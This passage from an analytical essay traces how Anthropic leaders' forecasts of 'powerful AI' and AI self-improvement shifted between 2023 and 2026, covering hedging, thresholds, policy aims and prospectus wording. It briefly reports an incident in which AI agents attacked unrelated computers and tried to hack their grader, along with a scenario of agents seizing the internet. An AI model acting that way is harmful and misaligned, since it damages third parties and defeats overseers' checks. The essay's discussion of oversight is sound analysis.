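Efficiency also explains why he thought DeepSeek's success did not change the date. If costs fall fourfold a year, somebody should be able to match a year-old model for about a quarter of the price. He judged R1's base model to be about half as good as the leading American models on this scale, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend". He had already included such savings in his forecast, and the only surprise was that a Chinese company had achieved them first.

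Anthropic's own costs complicate the argument from budgets that he had made to Tangen. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose updated version had reached 50% on SWE-bench, was a mid-sized model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Much of the progress that impressed him in 2024 had therefore come from better methods, well before anyone spent $10 billion on a model. This is encouraging for someone who expects powerful AI soon, but it makes a forecast based on budgets less reliable, because nobody can plan when a better method will be found.

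Amodei may have meant by "most likely" that powerful AI had a more than 50% chance of arriving in 2026 or 2027. Or he may have meant only that those years were more likely than any other two, which could be true with a 30% chance. He went on to discuss what the world could look like "in 2026-2027", depending on whether China got the chips, which suggests the stronger meaning.

The date also mattered to his case for export controls. He believed that Chinese chips would not rival American ones soon. If powerful AI was two years away, China would have to buy or smuggle the chips, and controls could decide who built it first, whereas twenty years would give China time to make its own chips. He was writing as an advocate, and a long paragraph about possible delays would have weakened his case, though this doesn't show that he chose the date to suit the policy.

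### A harder threshold, and a firmer date

Set beside the best-known claim of 2023, the statements of these eight months look like this:

| Statement | Threshold | Date | How firmly | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to Patel, about August 2023 | Seems well educated for an hour | About August 2025 to August 2026 | "could" | Continued scaling |
| Amodei to Tangen, June 2024 | Better than most humans at most things | 2025 to 2027 | "a good chance", with conditions | Larger training budgets |
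| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could" | None given |
| Amodei to Fridman, November 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027, most likely with a mild delay | "not at all confident" | One level a year and fewer obstacles |
| Amodei at Davos, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | January 2027 to January 2028 | "relatively confident", according to Rusanov | Recent progress |
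| DeepSeek essay, late January 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "most likely" | Scaling, efficiency and reinforcement learning |

Between the first row and the last, the end of the window moved sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The predicted capability changed much more, from a model that could keep up a conversation to one that could outdo nearly everybody at nearly everything, so "two to three years" was a far bolder forecast by Davos than it had been in 2023. Amodei did not contradict himself, because in 2023 he had put the harder capabilities at some unspecified time after the easy one, and he was now giving them a date.

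It is harder to tell why the claim became firmer. In October Amodei gave only an earliest date, perhaps because he wanted to move on to the benefits and didn't need a best guess. If so, "most likely" in January might have revealed an opinion he already held. But he did give a best guess in the Fridman interview in November, and it was later than the straight-line extrapolation, which counts against this explanation. Between then and the end of January, he either stopped expecting a delay or decided it would be short enough to fit within 2027.

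Amodei had some grounds for greater confidence, especially the early gains from reinforcement learning. Read literally, the DeepSeek essay also sets a slightly lower threshold than "powerful AI", because being smarter than almost all humans doesn't require being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner or working alone for weeks. But he used it to describe the same "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", and he did not mention that eleven weeks earlier he had expected a delay. "Most likely" did not become Anthropic's settled wording either, and in its March letter to the White House the company went back to "could".

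## What did Amodei say as 2026 approached and began?

After the DeepSeek essay, Amodei kept naming 2026 and 2027 as arrival dates, mostly to argue for other things he wanted, such as more safety research or more candor about job losses. In January 2026, he again explained his reasons for those dates.

### A deadline for safety research

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei treated the arrival of powerful AI as a deadline for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Developers choose how to train a model, but the result is billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, so developers can't tell why the model picks one word over another or whether it tends to deceive people. Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reliably find problems such as a tendency to deceive, even in very advanced models.

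Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capability, and gave dates for both. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would succeed within five to ten years, or by some point between April 2030 and April 2035. But AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027". He thought it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked.

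The essay gives the soonest date AI might arrive, but its date for interpretability is one Amodei was confident of meeting. This makes the gap look wider than two central estimates would. It is a sensible way to plan for a danger, since protections should be ready before the earliest likely arrival, but it makes the essay poor evidence of his best guess. Amodei had written "most likely" in January, and Anthropic had written "could" in March. Someone warning about a deadline would probably write "as soon as" whichever of these he believed.

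Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would help close the gap. He thought they could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that democracies could spend part of it on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. But if powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, his earliest date, and interpretability matured in April 2030, as he bet, even waiting for a full two years would not be enough.

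Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was a target rather than a forecast, and it sounds less demanding than a full "MRI" of a model's inner workings. Researchers had a long way to go. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features (concepts that a model represents internally) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If he was right, Anthropic had found about 3% of Sonnet's features at best.

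Interpretability research was also moving quickly. Amodei wrote that a year earlier, nobody could trace a model's reasoning or find millions of concepts inside it. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Despite this progress, Amodei allowed up to ten years for interpretability, whereas he had relied on similar progress in AI to call 2026 or 2027 the most likely date for powerful AI. He might have defended the difference by saying that no scaling law predicts how much understanding a larger budget will produce.

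### Two years and ten years

In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican proposal in President Trump's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He wrote in the New York Times that such a ban was too blunt for a technology moving so fast. The business news site Quartz and, some months later, Fortune quoted him as writing in the article that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years" and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

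Two years from the article is June 2027, within the range he had been giving for powerful AI. But he was forecasting a changed world, which is harder to achieve than building the system. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had described much of the change as happening in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrived. If it arrived at the beginning of 2026, June 2027 would be less than eighteen months later. He may have meant a faster kind of change, perhaps in military power, or he may have been writing loosely for a newspaper; the word "fundamentally" is too vague to tell.

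Amodei's argument against the ban didn't depend on his two-year estimate, which mainly made the case more urgent. The ban would have lasted until about 2035, so someone who expected powerful AI in 2032 had much the same reason to oppose it. The ten years he mentioned match the length of the ban, and by saying "all bets are off" he declined to forecast.

Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to agree on a national transparency standard for AI companies. He argued that a ban on state regulation without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

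### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He expected losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and other professions, and accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

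It is easy to take this as another date for powerful AI, but it is a claim about the economy. Several things have to happen for it to come true:

1. Models become able to do most of what junior office workers do.
2. Companies buy them, connect them to their own systems and trust them with the work.
3. Companies then cut jobs or stop hiring, when they could have kept the same staff and produced more.

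Only the first step is about what AI can do, and it requires much less than powerful AI, because a junior analyst's job doesn't require outthinking Nobel Prize winners. Half of these jobs could therefore disappear without powerful AI ever existing. Powerful AI could also exist for a year or two while most law firms kept hiring graduates.

Amodei relies on this distinction between a capability existing and spreading when he says the economy could take up to five years to feel the effect of an AI that may be one or two years away. He had already told Patel in 2023 that companies need time to fit even a capable model into the way their staff work.

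Critics can reply that slow diffusion is a convenient explanation for any effect that fails to appear. The February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast has a chapter called "Is diffusion cope?", where "cope" means a comforting excuse. The distinction between capability and diffusion is sound in principle, but nobody can check it from unemployment figures, so testing Amodei's arrival date requires looking directly at what models can do.

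The slow spread of AI also explains only the latest date in Amodei's forecast for heavy job losses. In January 2026, his earliest date for those losses was one year away, the same as for powerful AI. Losses that early make sense if weaker models can already replace junior staff.

He repeated the jobs claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, and again in an essay the following week, according to Fortune (2026). The window was still one to five years. If he meant it to start from the new date, it now ran from January 2027 to January 2031, eight months later than the one he had given Axios. Axios wrote "wipe out" and Fortune wrote "eliminated", but Amodei wrote of disruption in his essay, which may not eliminate a job.

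### "That far off"

On 20 January 2026 Amodei appeared at Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in a session called "The Day After AGI". According to a transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day, the moderator, Economist editor Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model with the abilities of a Nobel laureate across many fields "by 2026 or 2027", and asked whether he still stood by that prediction.

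Amodei said it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen, but "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off". He was defending the date while allowing for some error, though he didn't say how much. Because 2026 had already begun, a miss would almost certainly mean that powerful AI came late. If it came late by the "year or two" that he allowed on the Dwarkesh Podcast a month later, the end of the window would move to 2028 or 2029.

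Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a summary of the session, reported that Amodei had maintained his prediction. He reasoned that models were getting better at writing code and doing research, so they could help build successors that would be better still at both. Hassabis was more cautious, putting the chance of human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%. He said that coding and mathematics were advancing quickly but the natural sciences were harder.

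This objection matters because AI research consists largely of code and mathematics. A loop in which models improve their successors might therefore produce a superb programmer well before a superb biologist, and Amodei's definition requires both. Amodei himself had told Fridman that biology lacks the quick check that programmers get by running their code.

Hassabis's forecast of an even chance by 2030 leaves room for a smaller chance by 2027. It is therefore compatible with the claim that powerful AI *could* arrive by 2027, but it contradicts the "most likely" in the DeepSeek essay.

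Amodei and Hassabis may not have been forecasting the same thing, either. Minton Beddoes asked about Nobel-level ability, while Digital Watch reported that Hassabis was forecasting human-level ability. A World Economic Forum podcast with both men described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". If Hassabis meant human-level ability, the lowest of these thresholds, he and Amodei disagreed by more than their dates suggest.

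### Back to "1–2 years"

Six days after the session, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it, he repeated his 2024 remark that the timing of powerful AI could fill a separate essay, and gave what he called a very brief explanation of why it might come very soon.

He began with scaling. Every few months, he wrote, people decide either that AI is "hitting a wall" or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the models improve smoothly at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". The limit to measurable skills is important because powerful AI has to write working programs, write extremely good novels and use good judgment over a month of independent work, and researchers can measure the first much more easily than the other two.

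He then compared the models of January 2026 with those of three years earlier. He wrote that the older models had struggled with elementary arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, while the new ones were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing them almost all their coding. That description of the older models is harsher than the one he gave in mid-2023, when he compared Claude to an intern in most areas and a savant in a few, and it makes the progress since then look greater.

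The third reason was the feedback loop he had described at Davos. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he said this was already "substantially accelerating" work on the next models. According to Axios, AI did 90% of the programming behind the company's products. Amodei therefore thought a simple extrapolation probably underestimated the rate of progress.

AI writing a large share of the code doesn't by itself show that research has sped up much. Suppose coding takes half the time of a research project, and choosing experiments and waiting for results take the rest. If AI did all the coding instantly, research would only double in speed. For research to go much faster, AI would also have to choose the experiments, and the wait for results would remain.

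Amodei also gave the same window, one to two years, for powerful AI and for AI that autonomously builds its successor. If AI that builds its successor is supposed to bring about powerful AI, its window should be earlier, unless powerful AI follows very soon after. He didn't say which he expected first.

Some of Amodei's evidence was private. He referred to five years of watching progress from inside Anthropic and to models due in the next few months, and wrote that he could "feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down". He called his view an intuition, which outsiders can't check, although few people were better placed to form one.

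Near the start of the essay, Amodei wrote that nothing in it was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. Yet he also gave powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years. These statements are hard to reconcile, and a reader could quote either as his position, but they don't quite contradict each other because the first is mainly about the risks. If "the next few" years means three to five, his firmest claim has a deadline between 2029 and 2031. That would be close to the date Hassabis gave, and the two would differ mostly in how confident they are.

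The essay also replaced the calendar years "2026 or 2027" with a window of one to two years from its publication. The earlier range ran from January 2026 to December 2027, and the new one runs from January 2027 to January 2028. The end hardly moved, but the start moved a year later, which removed almost all of 2026, even though Amodei had defended "2026 or 2027" on stage the week before.

Amodei's predicted window had not changed since his interviews at Davos in January 2025. He said two to three years then, and a year later he shortened the estimate by a year, as a forecaster holding to a date should. He did not shorten the jobs estimate, which stayed at one to five years.

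However, a reader who sees "1–2 years" at the end of 2026 will think Amodei predicted powerful AI almost a year later than he did, unless they notice that the essay is from January.

Some coverage made the new date sound firmer than he had. Fortune wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and suggested this might be his most explicit prediction yet. That leaves out his statement that it could be "considerably further out".

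In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei had written "could" and not "probably will be", and called the passage "not a full doubling down". He worried that Amodei had been less careful elsewhere in the previous two weeks, and that people would accuse Amodei of a stupid prediction if powerful AI had not arrived by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by then at less than 10%, but considered that high enough to be worth preparing for.

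## Why did later 2026 statements turn to AI that builds AI?

In January 2026, Amodei gave dates for the arrival of both powerful AI and AI that autonomously builds its successor. Between June and November, he and Anthropic talked increasingly about the second because they had new evidence of it from inside the company and wanted governments to control it. Their dates for it became vaguer as they talked about it more.

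### Tasks that take weeks

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro. They used figures from METR, a research organization that tests AI models, to project when AI could complete very long tasks. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It was now doubling roughly every four months. If this continued, they wrote, models could take on tasks lasting days by the end of 2026 and tasks lasting weeks in 2027.

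The forecast doesn't depend on the fast trend lasting. If task length doubled every four months from 12 hours in March 2026, it would reach 96 hours, more than two working weeks, by March 2027. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, it would still reach 96 hours by December 2027.

The forecast is also a much smaller claim than a forecast of powerful AI. Working alone for weeks is part of one of the six properties Amodei uses to define powerful AI, and a model that fails at half its tasks would need a lot of supervision. Checking the forecast will also require new tests. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that April, managed at least 16 hours, because its tests included too few longer tasks.

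Anthropic was much less definite about AI that designs its own successor. In a timeline of how its staff work, it dated this last stage "20XX?", which covers the rest of the century. It wrote that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable", though it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Clark was more specific elsewhere, giving a 60% chance by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

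Claude could already carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but it was much worse at deciding which experiments were worth doing, which gave Anthropic a reason to hesitate. To measure this judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November.

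However, these were moments when the person had done badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore often catch a researcher's mistake but seldom improve on a good decision, and AI that works without people would have to make the good decisions too. Anthropic called it "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could produce this kind of judgment.

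It answered that AI might not need much of it to speed up research. Most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude was already good at this. If people spent their time choosing directions and Claude did everything else, each researcher could oversee far more work. This is a good argument for faster progress, but it assumes people stay in charge, so it is weak evidence that AI will soon build its successor alone.

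Anthropic described three possible futures without giving probabilities. It thought progress was unlikely to stall. The evidence suggested that AI would do most AI development work while people set the direction and judged the results. Full self-improvement was "plausible" if the trends continued and models acquired the creativity they lacked. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) concluded that "AI that builds itself is on the horizon", which makes full self-improvement sound like the expected future.

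### Powerful AI, if scaling continues

Amodei was still giving a timeline for powerful AI. On 10 June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer". The year or two is how long scaling has to continue. If powerful AI arrived as soon as that period ended, the window would run from June 2027 to June 2028, five months later than the one he gave in January.

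"Likely" sounds firmer than the "decent chance" he had given in January for powerful AI in one to two years, but it now depended on scaling continuing, so he may not have changed his mind. If he thought scaling had a 70% chance of continuing, and that powerful AI had a 70% chance of following if it did, his overall probability would be 49%, which most people would call a decent chance.

Amodei used the date to argue for passing laws quickly. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time, he wrote, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. He wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration for AI, with independent tests of the most capable models and government authority to block dangerous ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He otherwise wrote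 little about recursive self-improvement in the essay. He mentioned that AI's ability to build better AI might add to economic growth, and he referred readers to Anthropic's report in a footnote.

Amodei repeated the older forecast in his June essay, less than a week after Anthropic published its report. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic changed the subject, and adopted the open-ended date "20XX", because "late 2026" was approaching. Concern about self-improvement had also spread well beyond the company. In July more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, took the letter to imply that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, although its signatories gave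 no date for this.

### "Drastically faster"

By September Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* added that this self-improvement was not yet fully autonomous. The distinction is important because in June Anthropic had used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that designs its successor by itself.

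In January, Amodei had put the end of his window for powerful AI at January 2028, sixteen months after this essay. If AI had begun to advance twice as fast, the same progress would take eight months, and the window would end in May 2027. But his January forecast may already have allowed for some of this acceleration, so the word "drastically" doesn't show how much earlier he now expected powerful AI.

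The essay's most precise date is for a possible AI takeover of the internet. Amodei described an incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that "in 6–12 months", between March and September 2027, a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines if it behaved as badly, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

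This capability is narrower than powerful AI, because the agents would have to be extremely good at hacking and working together but wouldn't need to write novels or understand biology. Amodei's warning is about what such agents "could be capable of", so, as with his 2023 warning about biological weapons, the absence of a disaster by October 2027 would not show that he was wrong.

He also wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", or by sometime between 2031 and 2036. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had counted the same five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. If he still meant that, powerful AI would have to exist already, but in the September essay he treated the most dangerous levels of capability as still to come. He was probably writing loosely in an introduction, but the new wording puts the cures sooner than his original forecast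 did.

### Forecasting what you want to delay

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and that developers could use the time to make them safer. This makes his forecasts harder to test. His forecast of powerful AI by January 2028 now depends on companies and governments not doing as he asks. If they do, a missed date wouldn't necessarily show that the forecast was wrong.

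If powerful AI arrives in 2029, his forecast was wrong unless a real slowdown delayed it, in which case the forecast may have been sound and his campaign successful. He has allowed for this to some extent since 2023, when he told Patel that a deliberate slowdown was the main thing that could stop his forecast from coming true. At the time he was describing something other people might do, but he is now trying to bring it about, and he runs one of the few companies that can.

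Amodei can blame any late arrival on a slowdown, so a fair test has to estimate how long the slowdown delayed progress and extend the deadline by no more than that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) made the delay easier to estimate by describing steps Anthropic had already taken and laws Amodei wanted.

Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

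Häggström, who thinks AI companies should stop altogether, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the level he fears. Six of Anthropic's own 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, which would hardly change when powerful AI arrives. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add up to about 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. Both totals are upper limits because people and older models can keep working during each wait, so the law might delay powerful AI by about a year.

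The same goes for the six-week delay, which would extend a window ending in January 2028 to about March. Even that assumes Anthropic builds powerful AI first, because its delay does not stop another company from doing so. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei nonetheless called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

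Outsiders disagree about how long a useful slowdown would have to last. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. If governments followed that advice, Amodei's dates for powerful AI would no longer be testable. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently expects AI to keep advancing, and most of his forecast should still apply under the policies he supports.

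However, he had moved away from precise dates for full self-improvement. Freedom Bunker reported that he thought today's AI could not build a successor without people, but might be able to "in the near future". In January he had said one to two years. The vaguer wording gives forecasters almost nothing to check, but it suits someone asking for a law, because legislators have a reason to act whether the capability is six months or three years away.

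The call for restraint could also help Anthropic commercially. Hindustan Times pointed out in June that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much.

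### What "imminently" referred to

Anthropic gave its most urgent warning in an amendment to its share prospectus on 2 November. It told investors that it might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It based this warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic had not identified any existing model as past the threshold but was still evaluating the data.

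The definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules linking safety measures to what its models can do. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the threshold has three parts:

- **Speed.** Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The doubled rate has to be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
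- **Cause.** It is plausible that much of the increase comes from automating research or engineering, and not from other things such as more staff or more computing power.
- **Direction.** If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would have to produce the gains of two such years, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough to achieve that.

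The words "observes or expects" matter because they allow Anthropic to meet the definition before the faster progress shows up in a finished model. This is why the company could say that it might be about to cross the threshold while also saying that no existing model had done so. METR published a study three days after the amendment that put Anthropic's recent rate of improvement at about 1.9 times the earlier one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

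Headlines again made the claim bigger. The Colombian technology site behind ENTER.CO's *Anthropic* announced that the company's AI was already close to improving itself, though the article went on to explain the doubling threshold correctly. People could choose every research project and approve every model at a company that was progressing twice as fast as before. Three different stages are easy to confuse here:

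| Stage | What people still do | When, according to Anthropic or Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps build the next model | Choose goals and review the work | Already happening by June 2026 |
| AI doubles the rate of progress | Possibly still direct the research | Perhaps imminently, as of November 2026 |
| AI builds its successor alone | Supervise, at most | One to two years (January); "20XX?" (June); "in the near future" (November) |

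Even the second stage may be hard to date after the event. According to ENTER.CO, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The third stage also involves a choice. Infobae quoted the company as saying it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive models without meaningful human supervision, whenever that became technically possible. This was a judgment about safety, and Anthropic left open when the capability would exist.

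This seems to conflict with Mowshowitz, who concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI development. The two are compatible if Anthropic means to automate nearly all of its research and keep people supervising it. But if Anthropic believes it must automate to survive, it will be under pressure to supervise less.

### Writing for investors

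American securities law helps explain why Anthropic wrote "might" and "imminently" in the same sentence. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, if it was false or misleading about something important when it took effect. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show they took reasonable care. Congress later gave companies some protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

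These rules discourage a company from naming a year for powerful AI. If that year passed without it, investors who had lost money on the shares could challenge a specific claim. Amodei could write in an essay that powerful AI was "likely" within a year or two of further scaling, but the same sentence in a prospectus would be much riskier, particularly if investors could argue that it had helped sell the shares.

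Saying nothing is also legally risky. If Anthropic's internal estimates showed that AI was about to speed up its research dramatically, with possible consequences for safety and regulation, omitting those estimates could mislead investors. Courts have also allowed lawsuits against companies that described a problem as something that might happen when it already had, so saying that no existing model had passed the threshold protected Anthropic as well as informing its readers. Explaining that the warning rested on internal estimates also protected the company, because an opinion in a prospectus can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis.

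The amendment is good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously in November, since companies don't usually add "imminently" to a standard list of risks. But because that section exists to warn investors about what could go wrong, the wording is poor evidence of how likely the possibility was. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* counted more than 90 pages of such warnings, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the prospectus downplayed the danger and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A prospectus can include a frightening warning and still downplay the danger, because the warning loses much of its force among 90 pages of others.

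The passages that Infobae, ENTER.CO and Hindustan Times took from the filing do not give a year for powerful AI, and Anthropic's spending commitments do not indicate one either. The company had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business under contracts running into 2029. These sums show that it expects enormous demand for computing power, but it would need that capacity whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2032, or if Claude simply kept winning customers.

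## Did the other co-founders give the same dates?

Jack Clark gave Congress the same date for powerful AI that Anthropic had published three months earlier. Jared Kaplan's dates were later and usually for other capabilities. Both men later gave dates for AI that trains its own successor, and Clark included probabilities with his.

### Clark before Congress

On 25 June 2025 Clark testified to a House committee on competition with China. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said he believed that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". The web page that introduced Anthropic's March letter to the White House gave the same dates, but Clark used the letter's more cautious "could".

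Clark read this sentence aloud almost unchanged, then gave three other versions of the date under questioning, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). When Representative Darin LaHood asked whether there was a middle ground on the proposal to stop states from regulating AI, Clark answered that extremely powerful systems would be built in the next 18 months or so, and that "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". A few minutes later he told Representative Seth Moulton that very powerful systems would be built "in single-digit years", which could mean as late as June 2034. He then told Representative Jill Tokuda that "if we are right, in several years" there would be a country of geniuses, and that Congress should be ready to discuss its effects on society in three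 or four years.

These answers are compatible, since a system built in 2026 would arrive within single-digit years, and its effects would take longer to appear. Clark may also have been thinking of the proposed ten-year ban when he answered Moulton, since any single-digit number of years would mean that powerful systems would arrive before the ban ended.

Clark's written statement was much more cautious than his answer to LaHood. In the statement, he wrote "I believe" and "could", giving a personal view of what was possible. When he was arguing for a federal law in his answer to LaHood, he dropped the hedge and said "we expect", which made it a company forecast of what would happen. The statement is better evidence of his considered opinion because he had time to choose the words.

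Clark's threshold was also looser than Amodei's. He described powerful AI as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities" and called the country of geniuses a useful way to think about it, but he listed none of the six properties in Amodei's definition. A model could be a major advance on those of June 2025 and still be far less capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

Clark gave the committee no argument for the date, although his written statement contains some relevant evidence. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, typically achieved a speedup of about 26%, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, achieved 200%. An experienced software engineer achieved 400%. In seven months, Claude's speedup rose from about a fifteenth of the engineer's to half of it.

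Clark included these figures to show that the Chinese company DeepSeek was behind, with a speedup of 8.5% for its latest model. They are also a reason to expect AI to become useful in building AI. However, speeding up an existing training program is a well-defined job with a measurable result, and a model could match the engineer at it without being able to decide what to train next.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who testified alongside Clark, was less willing to name a year. He told the committee that nobody knew when capabilities like AGI might arrive, and he called the belief that they might come very soon the "San Francisco consensus".

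### Clark's odds

Redwood Research reported that Clark stood by the company's forecast in September 2025, confirming that "something like this" was still Anthropic's view. That wording leaves some room for the date to have moved.

In the first week of May 2026 he made a forecast about a different event, an AI model fully training its successor. Axios reported that he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reported that he gave it about 30% by 2027.

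If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and the chance rises steadily during 2028, Clark's central estimate is around August 2028 or slightly earlier. His numbers also imply that he expects progress to speed up. A 30% chance over the 20 months to December 2027 is about 19% a year. If nobody has built such a model by then, the chance of someone building one in 2028 must be 43% for the total to reach 60%. This fits what he told Axios, that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

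In January Amodei had given a timeline of one to two years for AI that autonomously builds the next generation. Clark gave it only about a 30% chance by the end of those two years. The forecasts are compatible if Amodei meant the soonest it might happen, but not if he meant it would probably happen within two years.

Clark's odds are harder to reconcile with his own testimony. Redwood Research, which counted automating AI research as part of powerful AI, worked out what would have to happen for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. In that timeline, AI takes over AI research a month earlier. If AI that can build its successor has to come before powerful AI, then powerful AI can be at most as likely by any given date. Clark's odds would then put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at 30% or less, although he had told LaHood that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology"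 by the end of 2026.

Clark may have become less confident in the intervening ten months, or he may have meant something less than Amodei's powerful AI when he spoke to LaHood. A third possibility is that the event Clark was forecasting might come later than the capability, because a company with an AI capable of training its successor could keep people involved for safety. Four weeks after giving his odds, he co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which dated this stage "20XX?". He evidently had a more precise opinion than the company was willing to publish.

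### Kaplan's two to three years

In December 2023, Kaplan still repeated Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps in the coming decade". He also reminded senators that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong.

By April 2025 Kaplan expected human-level AI much sooner. The notes to the podcast episode *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (Azhar, 2025) summarize his view that it was now likely to arrive in two to three years "instead of by 2030", which means between April 2027 and April 2028. The producers may have chosen the word "likely".

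A week later Kaplan gave a talk titled *Human Level AI by 2030* (2025) at the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics institute. The title is consistent with AI arriving in 2027, and speakers often choose their titles well in advance, so it doesn't mean he had gone back to his older date.

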